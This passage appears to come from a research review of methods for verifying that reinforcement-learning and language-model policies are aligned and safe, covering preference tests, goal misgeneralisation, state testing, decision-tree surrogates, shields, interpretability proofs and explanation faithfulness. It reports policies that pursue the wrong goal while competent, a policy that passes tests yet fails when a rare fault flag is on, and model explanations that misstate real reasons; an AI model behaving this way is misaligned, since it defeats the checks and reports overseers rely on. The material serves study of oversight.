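These two questions may not be enough if the island has a shortcut. Suppose the agent could cross one water cell instead of walking over six land cells. An agent with x = −1 and y = −3 answers both questions correctly but takes the shortcut, because −3 is better than −6. The tester should therefore ask about the shortcut itself. If the agent prefers the dry route, then y < 6x, and since x is negative, this also implies y < x. The original second question is now redundant, so two questions are still enough, but the tester needs a map of the island to choose them.

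If the agent can report its reward in any state the tester names, the tester can also calculate k weights from at most k reports. If the agent can report the weights directly, one question is enough.

### Asking what the policy would do

A trained policy usually outputs only actions, and Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of sampled actions can verify alignment exactly. A policy that chooses at random among four actions, only one of which is right, will give ten right answers in a row about once in a million attempts. Asking more questions makes a perfect score less likely but never impossible. In a finite problem, a tester who can read the action probabilities can verify alignment exactly by checking every state, but this doesn't show that a few answers settle the rest.

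Assuming that the agent is rational doesn't fully solve this problem. A car that is indifferent between waiting and hitting someone might happen to wait every time the tester asks. Waiting shows only that the car ranks no other action higher.

Brown and colleagues therefore compare approximate tests, which check whether the policy's actions in selected states are optimal under the tester's reward. One test selects critical states using Huang and colleagues' score, the gap between the best action's value and the average value across actions. The test computes these values from the tester's reward rather than the policy's own estimates, so a dangerous state isn't left out because the policy underestimates the danger.

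Another test uses Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), an algorithm from Brown and Niekum's *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that chooses demonstrations from which a learner can infer a reward. SCOT works out which of the necessary inequalities each possible demonstration would establish, then repeatedly picks the demonstration that adds the most new ones until all are covered. To turn the demonstrations into a test, Brown and colleagues hide the actions and query the policy for its action in each state.

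In Brown and Niekum's experiments, the grids had 81 cells and eight features, and SCOT chose 17 state-action pairs on average. From these, a learner inferred a reward whose optimal policy took a wrong action in 0.7 per cent of states. An earlier method estimated how much of the space of possible reward weights remained by sampling random points. Even with ten million points, it stopped after about eight pairs, and the learner's policy was wrong in 18.6 per cent of states. When the assumptions hold, a few well-chosen answers can determine nearly all the others, but the method that chooses them can easily stop too soon.

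Brown and colleagues tried their tests on misaligned agents in grids of various sizes:

| Test | Accuracy | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences between routes | perfect | few |
| Actions in SCOT's states | nearly perfect, with occasional false passes | more than the test below |
| Actions in one state per necessary inequality | high, but more false passes than SCOT | few |
| Actions in critical states | depends heavily on the cut-off | most |

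The critical-state test needed more questions as the grid grew, even when the number of features stayed the same. A lower cut-off made the test more accurate but added many more questions. Many of the questions were redundant because many states are critical for the same reason. For example, once a rational agent has shown that it avoids water in one place, asking whether it avoids water elsewhere adds little information.

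But those extra questions are redundant only if the agent applies the same weights everywhere. The policy described earlier brakes for pedestrians unless its fault flag is on. If the tester's features are collisions and travel time, no weights produce this behaviour. SCOT would treat a pedestrian with the flag on and a pedestrian with the flag off as the same question, and might include only one. A long list of critical states would be more likely to happen to include a state with the flag on, and so to test the assumption that SCOT relies on to save questions.

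### Two questions for every environment

The island questions apply only to that island. Brown and colleagues also prove that two queries can verify approximate alignment across an infinite family of environments that have the same states and reward but differ in their actions, their dynamics and where episodes start. This result doesn't require the reward to be linear in known features.

In the proof, the tester can build any environment and read the agent's entire optimal policy in it. The tester uses two environments. In both, the agent can either stay where it is forever or accept a gamble that leads to the tester's best state or worst state. Suppose the rewards are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and a certain state is worth 0.6 to the tester. In the first environment, the gamble leads to the best state with probability 0.55, so an aligned agent should stay. In the second, the probability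 is 0.65, so it should gamble. If the agent does both, its own scaled reward for the state is between 0.55 and 0.65. Each environment offers a similar gamble in every other state.

In general, the margin on either side is ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest loss of return the tester will accept. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the margin is 0.05. An agent whose reward is within 0.05 of the tester's in every state loses at most 1 in expected return, out of a possible 10, in any environment with that discount factor.

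However, each "query" here means reading the policy in every state. For the pedestrian crossing, two queries would cover 23,558 decisions. The agent would also have to work out the best policy for an artificial environment in which a car can stay 15 metres from the crossing forever or enter a lottery. A program that plans from an explicit reward could do this, but a network trained to drive cannot work out a new policy when the environment changes.

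A tester can't always learn enough from a single ordinary environment. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, show that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. For example, if no road in the test region freezes, comparing routes there can't reveal how much weight a car gives to avoiding ice. Their method first selects environments that reveal different things about the reward, then selects feedback within them. With the same amount of feedback, rewards learned this way led to better behaviour in new environments than rewards learned from feedback spread uniformly.

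### Results in a driving simulator

Few people could write down their reward for driving as a list of weights, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from a tester's preferences between pairs of simulated trajectories. They removed redundant questions and those where the two trajectories were almost equally good, then checked whether each agent gave the same answers as the tester.

With a simulated tester whose reward was hidden from the program, the best tests classified agents with 100 per cent accuracy. One of these tests needed six questions, selected from 100 the tester had answered. Collecting more than 50 answers improved accuracy very little. But the agents in this experiment were sets of reward weights, not trained networks, so they satisfied the assumptions by construction. Brown and colleagues also judged whether each agent was truly aligned by its answers to a much longer list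 of similar questions, not by how it drove.

In a pilot where the researchers supplied the human preferences themselves, the test's accuracy reached 72 per cent at best. They had aimed for a roughly equal mix of aligned and misaligned agents, so guessing would be right about half the time. They labelled each agent by judging whether one trajectory that was optimal for its reward seemed reasonable. They call this procedure unjustified because it ignores states that a reasonable policy would rarely reach. Some of the test's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels.

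### Does a trained policy have the right kind of goal?

Training a network on a reward doesn't guarantee that it will pursue that reward in new situations. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on CoinRun, a game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the policy still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a policy remains competent but pursues the wrong goal.

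More tests on the training levels would not have revealed this, because they could only have given the same half-space again. Let c be the weight on getting the coin and e the weight on reaching the end. In training levels, a route achieves both or neither, so comparing a successful route with an unsuccessful one shows only that c + e > 0. An agent with c = 10 and e = 0 gives the same answers as one with c = 0 and e = 10. A single question about a level with the coin somewhere else would distinguish them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

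The tester can ask that question only after thinking of "reaching the end" as a possible goal. If the tester's features include the coin but not the end of the level, the assumption of shared features is false, and the agent may pass the test. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the policy learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape should matter more.

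The CoinRun policy also raises doubts about rationality. It was trained with one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable, the policy ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. Yet the value estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin made no clear difference to them. The action network's goal seemed to be moving right, while the value network's seemed to be reaching the wall. Neither goal seemed to involve the coin. A policy that outputs only actions can't compare two routes, so a tester might use the value network to answer preference questions, but the answers here would reflect a goal the policy doesn't follow.

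Other trained policies come closer to having consistent preferences. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in mazes, some to reach one coloured shape and others to reach two in succession. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. For each agent, they gave every object a score and predicted that the agent would more often reach the higher-scoring object first. These predictions were correct for 89.7 per cent of the pairs they had not used to calculate the scores.

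That is much better than guessing, and it suggests that a few answers can often predict others. But a proof that relies on consistent preferences fails if one pair in ten is an exception. The agents' preferences also depended on their whole training history. Agents trained for a second goal still favoured features of the first, even when those features were irrelevant to the new reward. A tester who knows only the reward from the last stage of training therefore can't tell which features to ask about.

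### Making the assumption more credible

More varied training can rule out some wrong goals. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the policy went for the coin much more reliably in the test levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a smaller share might not be enough. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and the right and wrong goals require different behaviour in only one level in 1,000. A policy that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 0.001 in average return, so training that gets within 0.001 of the best possible average can still produce it.

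One proposal is to train the policy on whichever levels make its *regret* largest, where regret is the difference between the best possible return and the return the policy gets. If the policy ignores the goal, these will be levels where ignoring it loses a lot of return. A policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret provably also loses at most ε on average under any mix of the available levels. This would certify the policy's average return without assuming anything about its goal. But someone would have to establish that training had found such a policy, which means finding the levels where it does worst. The guarantee also requires that the levels that distinguish the goals are available for training and that the reward in them is correct. In experiments, current methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training, though they still sometimes produced policies with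 the wrong goal.

A tester can also check the assumption directly by using the weights she inferred from a few answers to predict the agent's answers to 100 further questions, drawn at random from the situations she cares about. One clear contradiction shows that the weights, the features or the assumption of rationality is wrong. If all 100 predictions are correct, she can be 95 per cent confident that the weights predict at least 97 per cent of such answers. A policy that goes wrong only when a rare fault flag is on would probably pass this check too.

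## Can testing some states prove something about all of them?

Most guarantees so far rely on an assumption about the policy, such as that it acts alike in similar states or pursues a consistent goal. Testers can sometimes prove a policy safe without such an assumption, by checking whether it would be safe even if it took the worst possible action in every untested state. If so, it is safe whatever it actually does in those states.

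*Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) presents a testing method based on this idea. The tester needs a model of the environment that lists every state, the actions available in each, and the probability of each possible next state. The tester also needs a definition of failure, such as leaving the road.

### One query at a fork

Suppose a robot starts at a fork. Going left takes it into a walled yard with 100 states, where no action can harm it and there is no way out. Going right takes it to the edge of a cliff, where it can step back into the yard or step forward and fall.

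Before running the policy, the tester can calculate two numbers for each state. The *pessimistic estimate* is the probability of staying safe if the policy took the worst action in every state not yet tested. The *optimistic estimate* is the probability of staying safe if it took the best action in all of them. The tester then runs the policy at the fork, and it goes left:

| State | Pessimistic, before | Optimistic, before | Pessimistic, after | Optimistic, after |
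|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each yard state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cliff edge | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fork | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The tester can skip the yard because, according to the model, nothing the robot does there can hurt it. At the fork, one query shows that the policy goes left. If the policy always takes the same action in the same state, it will go left there every time, so the tester can delete "right" from the model and recalculate. This proves that the robot is safe if it starts at the fork. Whether the robot is safe at the cliff edge remains undecided, but that matters only if it can get there some other way.

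If wind carries the robot to the edge on one in 100 attempts to go left, the pessimistic estimate at the fork is 0.99. The robot then fails at most 1 per cent of the time, even if it always steps forward at the edge. More generally, if the tested actions cannot themselves cause failure, the chance of failure is at most the chance of reaching an untested state where a bad action could cause it.

### Working backwards from danger

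Pranger and colleagues' program repeats a cycle. It calculates both estimates for every state and compares them with the required level of safety. If the requirement is a 95 per cent chance of staying safe, a state counts as safe once its pessimistic estimate reaches 0.95, and as unsafe once its optimistic estimate falls below 0.95. The program then ranks the states by how much the choice of action matters:

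rank(s) = maxₐ e(s,a) − minₐ e(s,a)

Here e(s,a) is the best possible chance of staying safe after the policy takes action a in state s. The program runs the policy in the highest-ranked states, deletes the actions the policy didn't take there, and starts again. Each deletion can only raise the pessimistic estimates and lower the optimistic ones. The cycle ends when the two estimates are close in every state or the testing budget runs out.

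In the example, this rule would test the cliff edge before the fork. At the edge, the robot's chance of staying safe is 1 if it steps back and 0 if it steps forward, so the edge's rank is 1. At the fork, the chance is 1 for both actions, because a robot that goes right can still step back at the edge. If the policy steps back at the edge, that one query proves all 102 states safe. If it steps forward, going right at the fork becomes fatal, the fork's rank rises from 0 to 1, and the program tests the fork next. The tests therefore work backwards from danger until they reach states where the policy avoids it.

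The ranking resembles Amir and Amir's critical-state score but uses the model instead of the policy's own estimates, so an icy bend will rank highly as long as the model includes ice.

### From 196 states to two million

Pranger and colleagues first tried the method on a small grid where the policy must never enter a patch of lava surrounded by slippery tiles. The grid has 49 cells and the agent can face four directions, which gives 196 states. After 33 queries, the program had classified every state, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. When it chose states at random but used the same calculations, it had to query nearly all of them.

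That policy had always started from the same position in training. A second policy, trained from starting positions all over the grid, needed only one round of queries. The program proved it safe in every state where safety was possible.

The next model had 25,517 states and represented a drone flying between buildings in wind. The policy had to give the drone a 95 per cent chance of avoiding collisions and staying within bounds. The researchers tested policies designed to be safe at five levels of wind. For the three lowest levels, the program proved the policy safe in every state where safety was possible. For the other two, it found 15 and 775 states where the policy was unsafe although a safe choice existed. In one wind setting, the whole process took about four and a half minutes, compared with half an hour when the program chose states at random.

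The largest example was the Atari game Skiing, with about 2.2 million states. Here the researchers also grouped similar high-ranked states into clusters and tested 20 per cent of each. The program marked a whole cluster as unsafe if any tested state failed, and as safe otherwise. This reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five, and the running time from 127 to 86 minutes.

However, clustering gives up the guarantee. The program tests five states in a cluster of 25. If exactly one of the 25 is unsafe, there is an 80 per cent chance that the program misses it and marks the cluster as safe. The original method can skip a state because, under the model, no action there matters enough. The clustered version skips states because the policy behaved well in similar ones, so it again relies on an assumption about the policy.

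### When the method works

As with any proof about outcomes, the model of the environment has to be correct. It must also be finite and small enough for a program to calculate estimates for every state, including those it never tests.

The policy must be deterministic and depend only on what the model counts as the state. If the policy also responds to the weather, but the model's states don't include the weather, querying the policy once in a state won't show what it will do there next time. Pranger and colleagues leave policies that choose actions at random to future work.

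The number of states that need testing also depends on how the dangers are arranged. In a field of 100 by 100 cells with a square pit ten cells wide in the middle, a robot that moves one cell at a time in four directions can fall in only from the 40 cells along the sides of the pit. If the policy turns away from the pit in all 40, the robot will never fall in, whatever the policy does elsewhere, so testers need to check only those 40 cells rather than the whole field.

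With more features, even the boundary around the dangerous states contains too many states to test. If a state has ten features with ten possible values each, a boundary that fixes one feature at one value contains a billion states. In traffic, there may be few states that testers can safely skip, because on a two-way road a sudden swerve could cause a crash at almost any moment. The pessimistic estimate therefore stays low until testers have checked nearly every state the car is likely to reach.

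### Proofs about a simpler copy

One can prove something about a surrogate policy trained to imitate the network, instead of testing the network state by state. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) did this with VIPER, a method that produces decision trees. A decision tree checks a series of conditions, such as whether the ball is left of the paddle, and ends in a *leaf* that gives an action.

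VIPER runs the network and fits a tree to its choices. It then runs the tree, because the tree's mistakes lead to states the network would have avoided. It records what the network would do in those states, adds this to the data and fits a new tree. After repeating this many times, it keeps the best tree.

VIPER's training data favour states where the worst action would be much worse than the one the network chooses, according to the network's estimates. The tree can therefore stay small by ignoring differences that hardly affect the score. For Atari Pong, VIPER produced a tree that played perfectly with 769 nodes (questions and leaves), while an older method that treated all states alike needed 7,967.

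A tree is much easier to check than a network because each leaf covers a set of states defined by a few simple inequalities. In a simplified version of Pong, the ball bounces off three walls and a paddle, and the player loses if the paddle misses. Bastani and colleagues used a solver to search for a ball falling from the upper half of the screen that would not be moving back up within 40 steps. If none exists, the player never loses, because the same argument applies after each bounce.

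The tree had 31 nodes and had played 50 perfect games. By the rule from random testing, those games show only that it probably fails less than about 6 per cent of the time. The solver found that when the ball starts near the side of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues added one question to the tree to fix this, and the solver then proved that the corrected tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

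The other results were more limited:

| Task | Nodes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong | 31 | never loses, after the repair |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | the pole stays up for ten steps, in an approximate model |
| Atari Pong | 769 | the action stays the same after small changes to five tested states |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | no proof; reward of 4,014, against the network's 4,189 |

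In Atari Pong, the researchers had no model of the game, so they could not prove anything about who wins. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also points out that people cannot work through VIPER's deep trees themselves, even though each decision follows explicit rules.

### From the copy back to the network

A proof about the tree covers the policy in use if the tree is that policy. If a manufacturer installs the network instead, the proof may not apply. The repaired tree for simplified Pong never loses, but the network might. Likewise, the tree's failures may not be failures of the network. The network handled the start that defeated the original tree, though Bastani and colleagues note that they had no way of knowing whether it failed from other starts.

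To transfer the proof from the tree to the network, we need a limit on how often they choose different actions. Suppose they agree in 99 per cent of states and an episode has 200 steps. If disagreements are independent, the chance of an episode without any is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. The proof does not cover the other 87 per cent, because a single different action can lead the network to states the tree would never reach.

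Disagreements may cluster, which would leave more episodes free of them. We can avoid assuming anything about clustering by adding up the chances of a disagreement at each step. To guarantee that 95 per cent of 200-step episodes have none, the average disagreement rate along the network's own path must then be at most 0.05/200, which means 99.975 per cent agreement.

Measuring that agreement by sampling would give no tighter a bound than counting failures directly, though. If the tree never fails, every episode in which the network fails must include a disagreement, so a set of test episodes will contain at least as many with disagreements as with failures.

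A solver could instead try to prove that the network takes the tree's action throughout each leaf. The 769-node tree has 385 leaves, and each would require a proof about the network, which the tree was meant to avoid. The proof would also fail for any leaf where the network switches actions slightly before or after the tree does. For those leaves, the solver could assume the network might take any action and check whether every possible outcome is safe, as the pessimistic estimate does for untested states.

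### Newer surrogates

Recent work on surrogates mostly measures their agreement with the policy rather than proving it. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, fitted surrogates to states near the boundaries between actions. In Ms. Pac-Man, they used 36 such states, each described by 16 features, and many different trees could fit so few states. *ReShap*, a later version of the method, uses all the states the policy visits in 1,000 episodes. It reports that decision trees generally did better than linear and logistic regression at matching the policy and earning reward. One of its Ms. Pac-Man policies took the same action throughout the recorded games, so a surrogate could match it perfectly in those games by always predicting that action.

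In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) turn a policy into logical rules and measure how often each rule matches what the policy does. Scoring each action separately can show, for example, that the rules describe braking well but steering badly, which an overall score might hide.

A surrogate that performs as well as the original policy may still behave differently. In *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs in the Context of Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao described the pole-balancing task with 12 yes-or-no statements, such as whether the pole is falling left. They recorded how often trained policies took each action under each combination of statements, and built a surrogate that takes the most common one. It succeeded in 78.16 per cent of runs,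 against 78.65 per cent for the originals, but it failed early much more often. Choosing at random between the surrogate and the original at each step, which should make no difference if the two are interchangeable, reduced the success rate to 72.95 per cent.

Grouping states creates a similar problem when the surrogate predicts outcomes. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) represents a policy as a graph of groups of states, with the average probability of moving from one group to another, and assumes that the next group depends only on the current one. Suppose a group contains 999 dry bends, where the car never crashes, and one icy bend, where it always does. If all the bends are equally common, the graph gives a crash probability of 0.1 per cent for every bend, including the icy one.

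### Blocking dangerous actions

Someone who trusts the tree more than the network and follows it whenever the two disagree is in effect using the tree alone. A *shield* leaves the network more freedom by blocking only the actions that are too risky.

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a shield and explain it. A program uses a model of the environment to calculate the risk of each action in each state, assuming the policy behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits an action if its risk is below a chosen limit. If every action exceeds the limit, the shield permits only the least risky one.

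Shielding and the method from Pranger and colleagues both remove actions from the model. Their method removes an action after finding that the policy doesn't take it, while a shield prevents the policy from taking it. A shield can therefore make a system safe without anyone testing the network. With a limit of zero, a car that starts in a state where safety is possible will stay safe in the model, however badly the network was trained.

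A limit above zero gives a weak guarantee over many actions, because the risk can add up. In one of Rieder and colleagues' examples, the limit is 7.5 per cent for each action. A policy that takes ten actions in a row, each with a 7.5 per cent chance of immediate failure, has a 54 per cent chance of failing at some point.

Rieder and colleagues explain the shield with several small decision trees. The first sorts states by risk. A state is critical, for example, if some actions are within the limit and others are not. A second tree explains which actions the shield permits in the current kind of state, and a third shows what could happen after a blocked action. In their example, a car is 4 metres from an obstacle, and the shield permits only braking. The third tree shows that if the car held its speed, it would be 2 metres away at the next step, and it would then be too late to brake.

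These trees match the shield exactly in every state of the model, unlike a surrogate that only imitates a policy. For a three-lane motorway, the shield was a table with 232,216 entries. A single tree for the same shield had 555 nodes. The first of the smaller trees had 57 nodes, and those at the second level averaged 45. Calculating the shield took about 50 seconds. The researchers have not yet tested whether people understand the trees.

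The explanation covers which actions the car is allowed to take, without showing which one it will choose. On an empty road, the shield might permit every action, so a car that stops there for no reason would still comply with it. The shield's guarantee also depends on the model being correct.

### Checking the network directly

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) also proves a bound, but for the original network, without a shield or surrogate. It covers policies that choose actions at random. The program divides a continuous set of states into regions and calculates the lowest and highest probability of each action within each region. It then uses a model of the environment to find the highest possible chance of failure within a fixed number of steps.

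For example, suppose a car hits someone only if it fails to brake twice in a row, and the probability of braking in the relevant region is always between 0.95 and 0.99. The chance of a collision is then at most 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, for every state in the region, including those nobody has tested. If the region were larger and the braking probability could be as low as 0.4, the bound would be 36 per cent, and the program would need to split the region to get a lower one.

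Choosing how to split regions matters because their number can grow very quickly with the number of features. Bacci and Parker verified policies for several standard benchmarks, but their bounds cover only a limited number of steps and depend on a correct model of the environment.

### Charging for what an explanation leaves out

The proofs about networks so far have not required understanding how the network works. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its outputs. An account of these parts is usually incomplete, but it can still help prove something about the whole network if we assume the worst about the parts it doesn't explain.

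Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small networks that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks were transformers, the kind behind language models, but with only one layer. They found that the network gives each number a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one. It then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so it usually outputs the largest.

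This account leaves out some smaller effects. Researchers often test such accounts by switching off the unexplained parts and checking whether the network still works. Gross and colleagues instead assume that the unexplained parts take whatever values would do the most damage, a method they call *pessimal ablation*. If the network would still give the right answer under that assumption, the real network must give it too.

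Suppose the explained part gives the right answer a lead of 5 points, and four unexplained parts can each add or subtract 1 point. In the worst case the lead is still 1 point, so the answer is certainly right. With six unexplained parts, the worst case is a deficit of 1 point, so the answer has to count as wrong in the proof. This may be far too cautious, because if each part is equally likely to add or subtract, independently of the others, all six subtract only once in 64 times.

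There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all. This gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. The more the proofs relied on the account, the less computation they needed, but the bounds were also weaker:

| Proof | Calculations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use part of the account | 34 million | 95.31% |
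| Use more of the account | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

In the second proof, a few cases can settle many others. Suppose the input is 5, 20, 63, 40. Gross and colleagues consider simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers but only one other number, such as 5, 5, 63, 40 and 20, 20, 63, 40. Because of how the network combines numbers, if it is right on all the simpler inputs made from the original four numbers, it must be right on the original too. This follows from the network's structure, so it doesn't depend on the network behaving similarly on similar inputs.

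The networks in these experiments were not reinforcement learning policies. A similar proof for a policy could show that it takes the right action in at least 95.31 per cent of states under a known distribution. For a driving policy, the remaining states might include every icy bend. A claim about accidents would also need a model of the environment.

### Why these proofs don't yet scale

The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors accumulate. When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of the network separately, the worst-case error from combining them was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the bound useless. They could have avoided this by multiplying the parts together exactly, but would have lost much of the saving in computation. In networks with many layers, there may be no short explanation of why the errors usually cancel.

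Better explanations give tighter bounds. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned competing explanations of some small networks into proofs. The networks had learned to combine mathematical operations, such as two ways of rearranging five objects. A new explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs, which showed that earlier explanations had missed something. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to judge explanations by accuracy and simplicity.

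Someone still has to write the proof for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a *crosscoder*, a separate network trained to describe activity in many layers using one shared list of features. The method takes the error in the crosscoder's description of one layer and calculates how much the next layer could magnify it. If each layer can double an error, ten layers can make it 1,024 times as large, not counting the errors they add. The researchers obtained meaningful bounds for parts of single layers in a language model with 33 million parameters, but not for the whole model.

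Other recent proofs are similarly local. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, find smaller networks inside a larger one that provably agree with it throughout a region of inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound how much a layer of a language model can differ from its surrogate, the simpler network researchers use to interpret it. Such a bound would let a proof about the surrogate apply to the original. Retraining one surrogate with the proof in mind reduced the bound by about 90 per cent, but their solver cannot yet propagate the errors through a whole model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that a clear gap remains between mechanistic explanations and safety guarantees.

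Gross and colleagues suggest that estimating what unexplained parts typically do may be better than assuming the worst. In the example with six unexplained parts, this would give an accuracy of 63/64 instead of zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that such calculations can be more efficient than sampling for wide networks with random, untrained weights. But an estimate of typical behaviour does not certify anything about a particular network, and training may have connected its parts in a way that makes their errors occur together.

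## Does the answer change when the policy is a language model?

A language model trained with reinforcement learning is a policy in the same sense as the program that drives the car. The state is the text so far, including the instructions, the conversation and the results of anything the model has looked up. The action is the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and the model assigns a probability to every possible token. Many models can also call tools, for example to run a command or open a web page. A tool call consists of many tokens, but counting the whole call as one action is usually clearer, since nothing happens outside the model until the call is complete.

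Several earlier methods don't work when the policy is a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts only ten tokens long, so no program can list the states. The pessimistic estimate and the shield both need a finite model of the environment. If a language model sends an email, its next state depends on a stranger's reply, which nobody has a model of.

Critical-state scores need action values, which many language models never learn. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used a common training method that doesn't need them. They sampled 16 outputs for each prompt and compared each output's reward with the rewards of the others. This scores whole outputs but doesn't estimate what would have happened if the model had chosen a different word halfway through. Entropy is still easy to calculate,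 but it mostly reflects uncertainty about wording. A model may have high entropy when choosing between "stop" and "halt", even if either word would do, and low entropy when writing a command that deletes a database.

Random testing still works on a language model, and so does editing a state and running the policy again. But people mostly judge language models by the reasoning the models write before acting, the explanations they give afterwards, and transcripts that somebody has selected. Unlike a decision tree or a saliency map, written reasoning is part of the policy's own output, so training can change it without changing the decisions it is supposed to explain.

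### Asking the model why

Mayne and colleagues applied their measure of how much an explanation improves predictions, described earlier, to 18 language models. In a typical case, a model receives a description of a patient, classifies the patient as having heart disease or not, and explains its answer. Five other language models then predict its answer for another patient who differs in one or two respects. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of similar cases from each of seven datasets, covering medicine, business and moral dilemmas.

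Explanations from all 18 models raised the predictors' accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, which was 11.0 to 36.5 per cent of the greatest possible improvement. The upper end is like going from 70 to 81 per cent correct. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models do not always give the same answer to the same question. But for one model that the researchers ran repeatedly, knowing its usual answers perfectly would have achieved 77.8 per cent of the possible improvement, while its explanations achieved 35.6 per cent.

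A plausible explanation might help no matter which model wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of the possible improvement. This is evidence that models' explanations of their own decisions contain some information that outsiders lack, but the advantage is small. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations achieved 35.9 per cent of the possible improvement and those from other families achieved 31.7 per cent, so most of the benefit came from information that an outsider could also supply.

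For between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, all five predictors made a wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so anyone who had relied on that principle would have predicted wrongly.

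Results also varied by subject, from 6.0 per cent of the possible improvement on moral dilemmas to 42.8 per cent on diabetes. Mayne and colleagues say their measure covers the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. The related questions were very close to the original, so a good score on patients who differ in two respects is weak evidence about a patient unlike any in the dataset. The study did not test models that had a reason to misreport their motives.

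### Training a model to name its reasons

Cheah and colleagues tried to make explanations more accurate by rewarding accuracy directly. Suppose a model is told that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the researchers insert the word "secretly", the model answers that Jordan wanted to take the credit. The model should mention the inserted word in its explanation if the word changed the answer, as it did here, and leave it out otherwise. It receives a reward of 1 for following this rule and 0 for breaking it.

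They trained two models with eight billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. The correlation between whether an inserted word influenced the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it reached 0.54 in one model and 0.40 in the other. The test set contained equal numbers of influential and irrelevant words. If the explanations omitted influential words as often as they mentioned irrelevant ones, a correlation of 0.54 means that they were right about 77 per cent of the words.

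The models didn't reliably learn to disclose influences in general. When the researchers tested the better model on a different kind of influence, such as a remark that "my teacher believes the answer is A", the correlation was only 0.18. The other model showed no transfer. An auditor who checked explanations only for inserted words would therefore know little about whether those explanations disclose the influence of a user's opinion.

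The reward can also become outdated, because Cheah and colleagues determined which words were influential from the model's answers before training. Training changes the model, so a word that used to change its answer may no longer do so, and the reward then favours an explanation that is accurate only for the model before training. They suggest measuring influence again at every step, and present this kind of training as one part of oversight rather than a guarantee.

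### Does the action follow from the reasoning?

For a model that drives a car, one can compare the written reasoning with the route it takes. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, describe such a model as a policy that first writes reasoning z about an observation o and then chooses an action a:

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

The observation appears in the last term as well as the first, so the model can choose its route directly from the camera image, whatever it has written. The reasoning would determine the action only if the image affected the route solely through the text. One could test this by changing "keep lane" to "turn right" in the reasoning and seeing whether the car turns.

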